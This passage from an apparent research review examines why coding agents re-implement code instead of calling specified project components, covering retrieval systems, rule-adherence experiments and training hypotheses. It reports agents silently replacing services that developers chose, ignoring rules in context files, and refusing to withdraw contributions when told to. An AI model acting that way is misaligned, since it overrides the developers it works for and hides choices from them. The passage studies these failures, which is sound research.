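Some researchers act on this view by building systems that find the right functions and put them in the prompt. Nan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *TICoder*, observe that a request often leaves out details that its tests make clear. One example is a request for a function that loads a configuration file. The request doesn't give the file's format, but the tests show that it is YAML, a common text format for settings, so the system can search for the project's YAML loader.

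TICoder works in four stages:

1. **Plan.** A language model reads the request and the tests and writes up to five implementation steps. A model acting as judge scores the plan for coverage, independence of the steps and level of detail. If any score is too low, the planner revises the plan.
2. **Find functions.** For each step, a model drafts a short piece of code. The system compares the step's wording with descriptions of the project's functions, and the draft with their code. It then selects the function with the best combined score.
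3. **Find examples of use.** The system looks up which other functions call the selected one. It groups callers that call exactly the same set of functions, keeps the most relevant caller from each group, and then selects the best of these.
4. **Write the code.** The model receives the request, the tests, the selected functions and the examples of how the project calls them.

The combined score in the second stage is a weighted sum:

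```
score = α × similarity(step, description) + β × similarity(draft, code)
α + β = 1
```

In Python the best results came with α = 0.8, so descriptions counted for more than code. Still, comparing code is a clever idea for this failure. In the invoice example, a model might draft `f"${cents / 100:,.2f}"`, which is almost exactly the body of `format_currency`. The system uses that draft to search for the original function. An example of an existing call would then show that the function expects cents, which could keep the model from passing it dollars.

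TICoder solved more problems than the best rival system in every comparison across two benchmarks and three models. The average relative gain was 11.52 percent according to the paper's abstract and 11.25 percent according to its results section. The largest gain on first attempts was with GPT-4o-mini on DevEval, a benchmark of 1,825 Python problems from real projects. The share solved there rose from 25.26 to 31.01 percent.

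Not all of that gain comes from better retrieval. Removing the examples of use lowered the result to 29.97 percent, while removing the tests from the final prompt lowered it to 27.78 percent. The rival, AllianceCoder, doesn't use tests. Nan and colleagues note that TICoder still outperforms it without tests in the final prompt, but in that comparison TICoder's planner had already received the tests.

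In *Effective and Efficient Context Retrieval via Partial Dependency Graph*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) instead follow calls between functions. A *dependency graph* is a map of the project that links each function to the functions it calls. Mapping all of a large project is slow, and every change to the code can make the map outdated. Their tool, DyRetriever, maps only the part it needs and discards the map afterwards.

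One of their examples comes from PyFilesystem, a Python library for working with files. The task is to write `iteratepath`, which splits a file path into its parts and depends on an existing function, `normpath`, to tidy the path first. A similarity search returned only five snippets, all scoring at least 0.792, so it missed `normpath`, which scored 0.592. A rival system based on a full dependency graph also missed it, because that system starts from the functions a file imports, and `normpath` was in the same file and needed no import.

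A developer might instead look at `parts` and `join`, two functions that also handle paths, and notice that both call `normpath`. DyRetriever imitates this. A language model reads the project's list of files, chooses some that look relevant and picks a few functions in them as starting points. It then reads one function at a time, lists the functions called there, and adds them to the candidates for the next step. The tool discards any function that doesn't exist in the project, since the model sometimes invents one. After at most ten steps, the model selects the five most useful functions it has read.

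The complete system, DyCoder, adds ten functions found by similarity. It solved more problems than existing retrieval methods, with an average relative gain of 25.63 percent on the CoderEval benchmark and 59.73 percent on DevEval. Some of those methods were weak. Against the strongest, RepoScope, the gain ranged from 4.1 to 18.1 percent. DyCoder took 148 seconds, compared with 1,096 for RepoScope, but used more tokens.

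A comparison in DyCoder best supports this view. On DevEval, the model Qwen3-Coder solved 12.90 percent of problems when it was given only the first line and description of the function it had to write. Adding similar functions raised this to 22.94 percent, and adding the functions from DyRetriever as well raised it to 46.88 percent. Missing code was a major obstacle for this model.

However, neither team measured reuse, so the gains don't show whether a model that received `normpath` called it or copied its logic into `iteratepath`. Unlike coding agents, the models in these experiments also couldn't search the project themselves.

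### An experiment with standing rules

Retrieval doesn't help if the model already has the instruction but stops following it. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) tested whether this depends on how developers arrange their context files. He ran 1,650 sessions of Claude Code on two TypeScript projects, which produced 16,050 functions. Most sessions used Claude Sonnet 4.6. The context file told the agent to begin the body of every new or modified function with the comment `// @tracked`, supposedly for an internal audit system. A program checked each function's syntax tree for the comment.

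This resembles the marker rule in the experiment by Tsuchida and colleagues, but McMillan's compliance rate is the share of individual functions that had the marker. None of the 1,669 functions from sessions without a context file had it, so any marker in the other sessions was a response to the rule.

McMillan varied four features of the context files. The table shows the results for Sonnet 4.6 on the main project:

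| Feature | Versions tested | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the file | 25, 100, 250, 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position of the rule in a 250-line file | line 2, 63, 128, 187, 250 | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| Number of instruction files | 1, 2, 4 | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Contradicting instruction in another file | absent, present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

None of the four had a detectable effect, not even the contradicting instruction, which told the agent never to put ordinary comments inside a function body.

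Failing to detect an effect doesn't prove that there is none, and McMillan's evidence of no effect is stronger for some features than for others. A *Bayes factor* compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. It favored no effect by about 10 to 1 for file length and about 19 to 1 for the contradicting instruction. The results for position and number of files have no such support. For those two features, the experiment can rule out only differences larger than about 6 percentage points.

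The position result is also weak evidence about long inputs. A 250-line context file contains only two or three thousand tokens, while Zhang and colleagues tested inputs of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. Moving a rule within the file hardly changes its position in a long session. Developers can reasonably stop worrying about whether a rule is on line 2 or line 128, but they can't conclude that distance never matters.

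### The decline within a session

The largest effect McMillan found was a decline as the agent wrote more code. Each further function in a session had about 5.6 percent lower odds of containing the marker. *Odds* are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a fall of 5.6 percent in the odds is not a fall of 5.6 percentage points in the compliance rate. For an agent that starts at 90 percent, the calculation for ten more functions is:

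```
starting odds:       0.90 / 0.10        = 9
after ten functions: 9 × 0.944^10       ≈ 5.06
compliance rate:     5.06 / (1 + 5.06)  ≈ 0.835
```

The rate falls from 90 percent to about 83.5 percent. If it starts at 65 percent, which is closer to the rates in this study, it falls to about 51 percent.

These figures are averages, and few sessions would follow them closely. Three of the five tasks involved enough functions to measure a trend. When the agent added a login system, compliance fell early but later recovered, so it didn't decline overall. The odds of compliance fell by 4.5 percent per function when the agent reorganized a sidebar, and by 17 percent when it built an analytics page. In the analytics task's interface component files, 98 percent of functions written among the first three of a session had the marker, compared with only 14 percent of those written sixteenth or later.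 Compliance stayed high throughout in files that defined whole pages or layouts.

McMillan noticed the decline while inspecting the data and had not planned to test for it. With more than 11,000 functions in the main analysis, chance is an unlikely explanation. The main problem is that the experiment didn't control what the agent wrote at each point in a session. If agents tend to write small helper functions late and leave the marker off them, compliance will fall even if the rule's influence hasn't weakened. The decline also appeared in a second project and with Claude Opus 4.6, but those sessions used the same tasks. An experiment that varied the kind of function separately from its place in the session could settle this.

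The decline fits the view that models lose sight of instructions as a session grows, and it is the best evidence for that view in this study. But other details fit it less well. In sessions with at least one omission, the first typically came at the fourth function, when little code had accumulated. After that first omission, the agent still added the marker to 55 percent of later functions, so it had not simply lost track of the instruction. In about a tenth of the main sessions, the agent explicitly acknowledged the instruction, yet 28 percent of the functions in those sessions lacked the marker.

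Compliance also correlated more closely with the number of functions than with the number of turns in the session. This may be because a model tends to continue the pattern of its own recent code, so one function without a marker makes the next omission more likely. Compliance would then decline even if the model could retrieve the rule. McMillan did not test this or any other mechanism and leaves the cause open.

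The task affected compliance more than anything the researcher varied in the files. Compliance was 45.1 percent for the sidebar and 71.3 percent for the analytics page, although the agent wrote a similar number of functions in each. Only the sidebar task mainly involved changing existing code, but one such task is too few to show that changing code is harder than writing new code.

A marker comment is also only a stand-in for reuse. The agent can add `// @tracked` to any function without understanding it. To follow the rule "format all money with `format_currency`", it has to notice that a value is money, remember or find the function, import it and pass it cents. Each of those steps can fail, so compliance could be lower than for the marker. But calling `format_currency` also saves the agent from writing the formatting itself, which might make that rule easier to follow than one requiring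 a comment that does nothing for the program. The rates of around 65 percent are therefore not an estimate of how often agents use a specified component.

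## The view that models prefer to write their own code

On this view, "prefer" means only that training made new code a more probable continuation than a call to the existing component. A model can have `format_currency` in its prompt, along with an instruction to call it, and still write a new formatting expression. Public code contains many short expressions that turn a number into a price, but no calls to a company's private function.

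The best argument for this view is that models leave components unused even when they can easily find them. The agents that Ma and colleagues tested opened at least 98.9 percent of the functions they had written earlier and should have reused, but called only 67.0 to 86.4 percent. In RepoExec, models also re-implemented helper functions whose code was in the prompt.

Training could produce such a preference in several ways. A model first learns to continue existing text, which favors patterns that are common in public code. Developers then often reward it for code that passes tests, even if that code copies an existing component. They may also train it on people's choices between two answers, and people may favor code that looks complete. All three could operate at once, but there is much more evidence about common patterns than about test rewards or human choices.

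### Early evidence from helpers and libraries

*Exploring Language Model's Code Generation Ability with Auxiliary Functions* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2024) reports an early direct test of this view. The researchers built HumanExtension, a set of 151 pairs of Python functions in which one function can do part of the other's work. They selected functions from HumanEval, a well-known set of small programming problems, and had people write an extended version of each. For example, the extended function `has_close_elements_in_array` can call the original `has_close_elements` to do part of its work.

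The prompt contained the finished helper function, followed by the first line and description of the function to write, but no instruction to call the helper. The researchers generated eight solutions per problem with each of 17 models and used a parser to check whether each solution called the helper. No model called it in more than 40 percent of its solutions, while 147 of the 151 solutions written by people did.

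Adding the helper to the prompt still improved the models' results, raising the share of correct solutions from 32 to 66 percent for the Python version of CodeLlama 34B. Solutions that didn't call the helper usually repeated its logic. The models apparently treated the helper as an example to imitate as often as a function to call, as one would expect if they prefer to write their own code.

Another experiment in the same paper fits the view less well. When the prompt contained nine functions, only one of them relevant, models called the relevant one mostly when it came last, right above the function they had to write. A fixed preference for new code wouldn't depend on position, so part of the result must come from models using some parts of the prompt more than others. All 17 models also date from 2023 or earlier, so the 40 percent figure is weak evidence about current assistants.

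*Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) examined two systems designed to collect reusable pieces while solving mathematical problems. LEGO-Prover writes formal proofs and saves lemmas, which are small proven statements that later proofs can use. It learned more than 20,000 lemmas, but only 1,233 of them appeared in the prompts for its final, successful attempts, and only one appeared word for word in two solutions. A looser count, by name only, found six lemmas that the system had reused once each.

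The other system, TroVE, writes Python programs to answer mathematical questions and saves helper functions as it goes. Over 3,201 test questions, it learned 15 functions and reused two of them in correct solutions, `is_prime` twice and `is_perfect_square` once.

The researchers then disabled reuse. When LEGO-Prover couldn't share lemmas between problems, it solved only one fewer problem in a sample of 12. TroVE did better without its library in three of the four subjects tested. Repeated attempts and error correction probably produced the gains that the systems' designers had credited to the libraries.

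These results show that a system can have a library and hardly use it, but they are weaker evidence about why. As Berlot-Attwell and colleagues point out, the questions may be too varied to offer much to reuse, and Python's existing libraries already cover most of what they have in common. A model can therefore be right not to use a library function, as when it leaves `is_prime` out of a geometry problem.

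### Familiar code and unfamiliar code

If familiar patterns compete with the prompt, an instruction has to overcome whatever advantage the familiar code starts with. Suppose that, without an instruction, the model is 200 times as likely to write a formatting expression as to call `format_currency`, and that the instruction multiplies the odds of a call by 1,000. These numbers are invented, but they show how the same instruction can succeed or fail:

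```
expression 200 times as likely at first:
    odds of a call = 1,000 / 200   = 5     (83 percent)

expression 2,000 times as likely at first:
    odds of a call = 1,000 / 2,000 = 0.5   (33 percent)
```

If this explanation is right, models will follow an instruction less often when the alternative is more familiar, and they will use well-known public libraries more reliably than private functions.

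Models have strong defaults when choosing libraries. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 525 Python tasks that named no library. The models used NumPy, a popular library for numerical work, in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solutions didn't use it. The prompt required an external library, which could have inflated that number, but prompts without this requirement produced similar preferences. *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?* (Latendresse, Khatoonabadi and Shihab, 2025) found similar defaults when six models answered questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow. The libraries those models chose had a median age of nearly eight years.

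Twist and colleagues also asked the models which programming language would be best for five projects where speed or control of memory mattered, and separately asked them to write initial code for each. The language a model used most was its top recommendation in only 7 of 40 cases. The models often recommended another language but wrote Python, so a model that can name a better option won't necessarily use it. The researchers suspect that the training data or later training favors Python, but did not test this.

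Popularity doesn't fully explain which services models choose. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models from companies with ties to a cloud or AI platform with three from companies without such ties. Each of the 20 test scenarios could use services from several companies. In single replies, some models chose services from their own company or its partner up to 18.8 percentage points more often than the unaffiliated models did. In agent workflows, the difference reached 39.2 points. All the models have presumably learned from much the same public code, so something specific to each company's training probably contributes.

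However, none of these models ignored an instruction, because the prompts left the choice open. A model that imports NumPy unnecessarily is also reusing existing code, if anything too often. These studies show that models prefer familiar code, whether that is a library or a new expression.

*What Fable Actually Chooses* reports that custom code made up 21.4 percent of the picks by Anthropic's Claude Fable, more than any single tool and up from 11 percent two model generations earlier. Its publisher, amplifying.ai, sells such measurements to toolmakers. The increase may mean that the preference for writing new code is growing, at least when the developer leaves the choice to the model.

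Agents may follow these defaults less in established projects. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 code changes proposed by agents. The agents imported libraries in 29.5 percent of the changes but added a new dependency in only 1.3 percent, and they used a surprisingly diverse set of libraries. They seem to have relied mostly on what the projects already had, although they would also have added few dependencies if they had written their own code instead.

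### When the prompt conflicts with the model's defaults

A model's defaults amount to ignoring a specified component only when they override something the developer has provided. In *The Invisible Hand*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) gave seven models code that already used a particular service or library and asked them to debug it, translate it into Java or make some other change. In one case, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash was given a program that used the speech recognition library Dragonfly and had a missing variable. The model rewrote the program to use Google's speech service.

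Such replacements occurred in 2.00 percent of about 571,000 responses. To test remedies, the researchers selected 200 prompts, aiming for half to be ones that had triggered a replacement before. On this set, the models replaced the service in 25.3 to 38.6 percent of cases. When the prompt told them to use the original service, the rates fell to between 3.3 and 15.4 percent. This is the closest evidence to the case of a named component, and here a plain instruction prevented most replacements but not all.

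Zhang and colleagues also compared the models' choices with market share, as a rough guide to how often each service appears in training data. Amazon had 32 percent of the cloud market and Microsoft 23 percent. But when the models chose a cloud host themselves, more than 30 percent of their code used Amazon and only 2 percent used Microsoft. A service's popularity may explain some of the models' preferences, but clearly not all.

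Another way to create a conflict is to change a familiar library. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 270 changes to Python libraries and chose 11 older models whose training ended before the changes. They described each change in the prompt and asked for code that used the new version. With only a short description, 74.64 percent of the answers at least attempted the change, and adding the full documentation raised this to 92.87 percent. The improvement was largest for functions that the libraries had removed or planned to remove, where CodeLlama-13B went from using the recommended replacement 16 percent of the time to 89 percent.

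A page of documentation can mostly overcome this preference, so it is not very strong. The remaining gap is also hard to interpret, because another model judged the answers and matched human labels only 91.4 percent of the time. Even with the most helpful prompts, 195 answers failed to adopt the change. The largest group of these, 42.1 percent, left out what the update required, while only 16.4 percent used just the old function. Familiar habits therefore account for some of these failures, but probably not most of them.

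Calling the function correctly was harder than attempting to use it. With full documentation, only 66.36 percent of the answers that attempted a change ran without an error. *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* (Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem with LangChain and other libraries that change quickly. Of 100 generated files, 84 contained at least one import error. In the most common kind, the model imported a real component from the wrong place, often its location in an older version of the library. A system that looked up current documentation and checked the code reduced library errors by 38.1 to 54.6 percent. In such cases the model tried to use existing code but relied on outdated information, which is a different problem from preferring to write its own.

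Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025), in *That's Deprecated!*, intervened inside the models. They first had three small Llama 3 models solve Python problems. Then they told each model that Python had removed or renamed a function the model had used, and asked for the solution again. All three models mostly kept using the old function.

The researchers looked for a direction in the models' internal activity that distinguished the two kinds of answer, then shifted the activity along it. On code problems, this made a model follow the prompt in 6 to 24 percent of the cases where it previously hadn't. This shows that internal activity affects which source of information a model follows, though the effect was modest.

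The prompts in these conflicts also falsely claimed that Python had removed these functions, so a model could have kept using them because the claim contradicted what it had correctly learned. A developer's instruction to use `format_currency` does not contradict any fact the model has learned.

None of these experiments varied the training data, so they can't show that common patterns in the data cause models to ignore components. A direct test would be to train copies of a model on data that differed only in how often it contained a particular expression, then tell each copy to call a private function that does the same job. If the explanation is right, the copy trained on the most examples of the expression should ignore the function most often.

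### Rewards based on tests

In *reinforcement learning* for code, a model writes several solutions to a problem, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring solutions more probable. Suppose the score is 1 if a solution passes every test and 0 otherwise. The model writes eight versions of `invoice_line`. Six contain a new formatting expression, two call `format_currency`, and all eight pass. Some common training methods compare each score with the group's average:

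```
advantage = score − average score = 1 − 1 = 0
```

Every version has an advantage of zero, so this group of solutions doesn't push the model toward either approach. A test-based reward of this kind preserves whatever preference the model already has. It creates a new one only if re-implementations and calls pass at different rates.

Whether solutions that reuse a component pass tests more often than solutions with new code depends on the component. In HumanExtension, solutions that called the helper passed more often than those that didn't, so test-based training on such problems would probably increase reuse. That comparison isn't entirely fair, because models may have called the helper mainly on easier problems. Training could instead favor new code when a component is badly documented, because models might often call it incorrectly and fail the tests.

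The claim that test rewards make models ignore components is a hypothesis, and it needs an extra assumption about which solutions fail. The evidence for it is indirect. Ma and colleagues found that pass rates barely moved as agents reused less of their own code, so a reward based only on tests would have changed little. To test the claim causally, researchers could train two copies of one model on the same problems, rewarding one only for passing tests and the other also for calling the required components. They would have to compare both copies with the original model, since the extra reward alone could explain any difference between the copies.

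### Preference for code that looks complete

In *preference training*, people or other models compare two answers to the same request, and training makes the model more likely to give the preferred kind of answer. A person who sees only the answers might well prefer a self-contained `invoice_line`, which they can read in full and run immediately, to one that calls `format_currency` from a file they can't see. If this happens often, the model would learn to write self-contained code even for developers who have the rest of the project.

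This explanation predicts that preference training reduces reuse, especially when the people comparing answers can't see the project. It also requires those people to overlook, or not mind, that a model has replaced existing code. A small study by Zhang and colleagues suggests that this is easy to overlook, since 87 percent of participants accepted a model's code without directly noticing that the model had replaced a service.

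But people who recognize the difference tend to prefer reuse. Lee and colleagues asked programmers with more than five years of Python experience to compare solutions to 17 problems that one model had solved correctly both with and without the helper. The programmers chose the solution that called the helper in 84 percent of comparisons and the other in 10 percent, mostly because the call made the code clearer and shorter. Preference training with judges like these should increase reuse.

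Comparisons of finished models don't show whether preference training affects reuse either. The helper raised the base version of CodeLlama 34B from 27 to 64 percent correct on HumanExtension, but the instruction-tuned version only from 42 to 50 percent. Lee and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning weakened the model's ability to use other functions. However, the tuned version saw the problem as a conversation and the base version saw it as an ordinary code file, so the format may have caused the difference. Instruction tuning also doesn't have to involve comparisons between answers, and the RepoExec results showed no consistent disadvantage for instruction-tuned models. The effect of preference training on reuse is also a hypothesis, and currently a weaker one than the effect of familiar patterns.

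### When writing new code is reasonable

A good programmer would sometimes re-implement an existing component too, although the explanations so far treat this as a fault. Suppose the project's price formatter were 300 lines long, had no documentation and wrote to a log file each time it ran. To use it safely, someone would have to find out what inputs it needs, what else it changes and how it fails. Writing three new lines might take less effort and carry less risk, and another team's later changes to the shared function wouldn't affect them. Even in Lee and colleagues' comparison, the programmers occasionally preferred the solution that didn't call the helper, because the call seemed like over-engineering.

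If models re-implement components for this kind of reason, they should do it mostly when a component is hard to understand and its replacement is short. Better documentation should also increase reuse. The results of Ashik and colleagues fit that prediction, although the documentation also supplied facts that the models lacked. *What Fable Actually Chooses* gives a more suggestive example, in which all 16 caches (stores of results for quick reuse) that the model wrote by hand came with a note naming Redis, a widely used system, as a later replacement. The model had not overlooked Redis, and starting with something simpler is defensible for a small project.

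HumanExtension is evidence against the objection, at least for small helpers. Its helper functions were short, and most came with descriptions. Solutions that called them passed more often, so rewriting them doesn't seem to have been safer.

The objection is also much weaker when a developer has specified the component. The developer has already decided that it is worth using, perhaps for a reason that isn't in the prompt, such as a plan to add other currencies next month. A model may still have a good reason to avoid the component, for instance if `format_currency` gives wrong results for refunds. In that case it can call the function as instructed and report the problem, or ask before replacing it. If it silently writes its own version, the developer may never learn that there was a decision to make.

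## The view that the instruction or the harness is at fault

Both explanations so far assume that the model received a clear instruction, but often it may not have. A developer may write "reuse our helpers where sensible" without naming a function. A rule may apply only "if a page shows a total", without specifying whether an invoice line counts. The context file may require `format_currency` while the user requests a file that imports nothing from the rest of the project. Or the rule may be in a contributor guide that the harness never loads. In each case the model may write its own formatting expression, and the code looks the same as if it had ignored a clear instruction.

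A low compliance rate can therefore mislead. Suppose that a rule reaches the model in 60 percent of sessions, that the model follows it in 90 percent of those, and that it never complies by accident:

```
compliance rate = share of sessions the rule reaches
                  × share of those in which the model follows it
                = 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54
```

The numbers are invented, but someone who saw only the 54 percent might well blame the model, even though most of the failures came from delivery.

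If this view is right, a strong model should almost always follow a direct, unconditional rule that has certainly reached it. Changing the wording or the harness should also change how often the same model complies on the same task.

### One rule in four wordings

Tsuchida and colleagues tested wording with the marker comment described earlier. Their 86 tasks came from ten real Python projects that already had a context file, and they added one rule as the last line of that file. The rule required the comment `# @tracked` directly below the first line of every Python function that the agent added or changed. They wrote it in four ways:

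- The direct wording simply told the agent to add the comment.
- A second wording gave the same order with a reason, that a code-audit system uses the marker to identify functions an agent has touched.
- The conditional wording began "If you add or modify a Python function".
- The prohibitive wording began "Never add or modify a Python function without the comment".

The researchers ran each task three times with each wording in four combinations of harness and model. As before, a single unmarked function made a session non-compliant. They left out the 284 of 4,128 sessions in which the agent changed no Python function.

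| Harness and model | Direct | With a reason | Conditional | Prohibitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 78.0% | 77.2% | 64.2% | 70.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.6% | 49.4% | 35.6% | 17.3% |
| Qwen Code, gpt-oss-120b | 6.7% | 20.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The conditional wording did worse than the direct one in all four rows, although the differences in the last row could be chance. Wording mattered far more for Sonnet 5 than for Opus 5, the stronger model. Giving a reason had no consistent effect. It made no real difference to Opus 5, lowered Sonnet 5's compliance by 22 points and tripled gpt-oss-120b's. A developer who tunes a sentence for one model may therefore make it less effective for a colleague who uses another.

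Tsuchida and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that an agent overlooks a conditional rule more easily because it must first judge whether its own action meets the condition. If they are right, the penalty could be larger for rules about components. An agent will almost certainly notice that it has changed a function, but it might not notice that the integer it is about to print is an amount of money.

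These results only partly support the view that the instruction is at fault. The wording made failure more likely, but all four sentences require the same thing, and the condition applied in every session counted because the agent had changed at least one function. A competent programmer would have added the comment in each case, so the wording does not excuse the model's failure.

Opus 5 also failed to comply in 22 percent of sessions with the best wording. Its failure rate per function could be much lower, because one missed function fails the whole session. An agent that changed five functions per session and independently marked each with a probability of 95 percent would comply fully in only 77 percent of sessions. But the rule was short and direct, and it was at the end of a file that Claude Code loads, so poor wording doesn't explain the remaining failures.

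The experiment used only one sentence for each style, and the sentences differ in length as well as form, so Sonnet 5's result for the prohibitive style may reflect that particular sentence. The 86 tasks came from only ten projects, so the differences are less certain than they would be if the tasks were independent. As in McMillan's experiment, the marker is only a stand-in for reuse.

### Rules that the agent never reads

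Even a well-worded instruction is useless if it never reaches the model. Yang, He and Zhou (2026) studied the delivery of instructions, among other things, in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*. Many open-source projects now have rules for contributions written with AI. Some ban such contributions, some require contributors to disclose AI use or run certain checks, and some reserve a step for a human. The researchers gave four agents 106 reported problems from 49 such projects and asked for a fix and a description of it for each problem, as a contributor would submit them.

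In 347 runs, the harness did not automatically load the file containing the relevant rule, and nothing in the prompt pointed to it. Agents opened the file in 12 of those runs (3.5 percent), and 242 of the 248 violations occurred in runs where the agent never opened it. Before choosing the tasks, Yang and colleagues had excluded rules they considered out of an agent's reach, such as those on project websites, so rules probably fail to reach agents even more often in practice.

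These rules cover how to contribute and don't mention components, but the lesson about delivery should apply to components too. If the requirement to use `format_currency` appears only in a contributor guide, an agent fixing an invoice will probably never read it.

To find out whether delivery was the whole problem, the researchers repeated the tasks with additions to the context file. One version added a sentence reminding the agent that the project had a policy on AI contributions, without describing it. Another quoted the rule itself. The table gives compliance rates for the two kinds of rule that ask for an extra step:

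| Agent | Disclosure, no addition | Disclosure, reminder | Disclosure, rule quoted | Checks, no addition | Checks, rule quoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro in OpenCode | 23% | 14% | 20% | 54% | 46% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex | 17% | 31% | 60% | 4% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 40% | 60% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 37% | 37% | 77% | 42% | 42% |

The disclosure results support this view. Quoting the rule roughly doubled the disclosure rate for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 and more than tripled it for GPT-5.3-Codex. The vague reminder helped less, and didn't help Sonnet 4.6 at all. Each rate is based on only 25 to 30 runs, so small differences mean little.

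Yang and colleagues credit reminders and quotation with improving compliance with both kinds of rule, but their own counts show almost no change in how often agents ran the required checks. GPT-5.3-Codex had the rule in its context file and still ran none of the required checks in 24 of 26 runs. GPT-5.5 ran them in 92 percent of runs whether or not anyone had quoted the rule, apparently because it runs checks by default. Its high score is therefore weak evidence that it follows instructions, as is a call to `format_currency` if the model would have made it anyway. To measure the effect of an instruction, an experiment needs comparison runs without it.

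The researchers also tried one round of feedback. After an unprompted run that broke a rule, they sent the agent a message that identified the exact rule and asked for a correction. For checks, this worked in 58 of 62 cases, including all 27 for GPT-5.3-Codex. So GPT-5.3-Codex could follow the rule, and a direct message succeeded where the same rule in a context file had failed. The message differed from the file in both timing and directness, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

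### Instructions that conflict

The bans on contributing produced the worst results. Even when the context file quoted the ban, agents declined to contribute in only 3 of 116 runs. Conflicting instructions might explain this, since the request was to fix a problem and the ban forbade contributing. Ding and colleagues similarly found that models usually put the developer's request above project documentation, although McMillan found no effect when another file contradicted his marker rule.

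But conflict can't be the full explanation. Agents withdrew their work in only 13 of 117 cases, even though the feedback message explicitly told them to. GPT-5.5 kept its contribution all 30 times. Yang and colleagues conclude that agents follow instructions to extend their work but resist instructions to undo it.

It's unclear what this predicts for components. An agent told in advance to call `format_currency` has nothing to undo. If it's told afterwards to replace its own formatting expression, it has to undo a little work but can still finish the task, unlike an agent that has to withdraw its fix. The experiment didn't include a case in between.

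### What the harness changes

Harnesses place the text of a context file at different points in the prompt. They also look for different file names, so researchers have to take care to give every agent the same rule. Tsuchida and colleagues saved each context file under the name the harness reads, and where a project had both an `AGENTS.md` and a `CLAUDE.md`, they kept only the larger one. Yang and colleagues put their additions in `AGENTS.md` and created a one-line `CLAUDE.md` that imports it. A team whose members use different harnesses could do the same.

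A harness can also load a file in full or supply only a pointer to it. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) compares putting the complete `AGENTS.md` in the prompt with giving a hint about where to find separate pages. A pointer saves space, but the agent then has to decide to follow it. The reminder in Yang and colleagues' experiment was such a pointer, and it was less effective than quoting the rule.

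*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three harnesses (Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK) on the same 50 command-line tasks. Most of the opening instructions were identical, but each harness used its own tools, method of loading files and retry rules. Pass rates for the same model differed by at most 8 percentage points between harnesses, and with only 50 tasks, most of these differences could be due to chance.

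Vats and Golev's main result is that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. If OpenCode really put that much more text in the prompt, an instruction would have far more to compete with. But the figure for Goose is suspiciously low. With Qwen 3.6 Plus it is about 750 tokens per turn, although a harness normally resends its instructions and the whole conversation each turn. Vats and Golev acknowledge that the harnesses may count tokens differently, and this could well explain much of the gap.

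The evidence on how agents fail is better, at least for one harness. Both models often submitted wrong solutions or ran out of turns in OpenHands-SDK, while neither failed by submitting a wrong solution in Goose or OpenCode. Goose and OpenCode look rather alike, although the researchers describe a separate pattern for each harness. In both, the largest group of failures has the same label, which the researchers explain as the agent stopping when stuck.

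Success rates have differed more clearly between harnesses on other tasks. In *GameLogicBench* (2026), which tests agents on video game logic, every model that ran in several harnesses solved the most tasks in Claude Code. Codex did all its file reading and most of its editing with shell commands.

Both studies show that a harness can change an agent's behavior, but not that it makes an agent ignore a component, because neither measured whether agents followed instructions. Tsuchida and colleagues did measure compliance, but they ran the Claude models only in Claude Code and the open models only in Qwen Code, so the large difference between the two groups could come from the models, the harnesses or both. The rule did reach gpt-oss-120b at least sometimes, since the model would hardly have written `# @tracked` in a fifth of sessions otherwise. OctoBench's results are similarly hard to interpret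 because its tasks differed between harnesses. A better experiment would run the same models in both harnesses with the same rule and tasks, and record the exact prompt each time.

### Tools named in context files

If faulty delivery and wording were the main problem, agents should do well with plain instructions that reach them. They seem to in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran four combinations of model and harness on 138 tasks from projects with context files written by their developers. Tsuchida and colleagues later took their tasks from this collection. The researchers also ran 300 tasks from popular projects without such files, using files written by a model.

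When a context file mentioned `uv`, a program that installs Python packages and runs Python code, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average. When no file mentioned it, they used it fewer than 0.01 times. For tools specific to one project, the averages were 2.5 with a mention and less than 0.05 without. A project's own tool is fairly similar to `format_currency`, because a model is unlikely to know it well from public code. The comparison is partly between projects that use a tool and projects that don't, which would exaggerate the effect of mentioning it. But agents also used these tools more with a context file than without one on the same tasks, so the files had some influence.

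Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that agents generally follow instructions in context files. Their figures rule out agents that ignore the files altogether, but an average number of uses doesn't measure how often an agent skipped a tool it should have used. An agent that ran `uv` 16 times in one task and never in nine others would also average 1.6 uses per task.

This may be why their conclusion differs so much from the results for the marker comment. Running a tool once raises the average, and it often helps the agent finish its task. The marker had to appear in every changed function and did not help with the task. Calling `format_currency` falls between the two, since the call is useful but the agent must make it everywhere it prints money.

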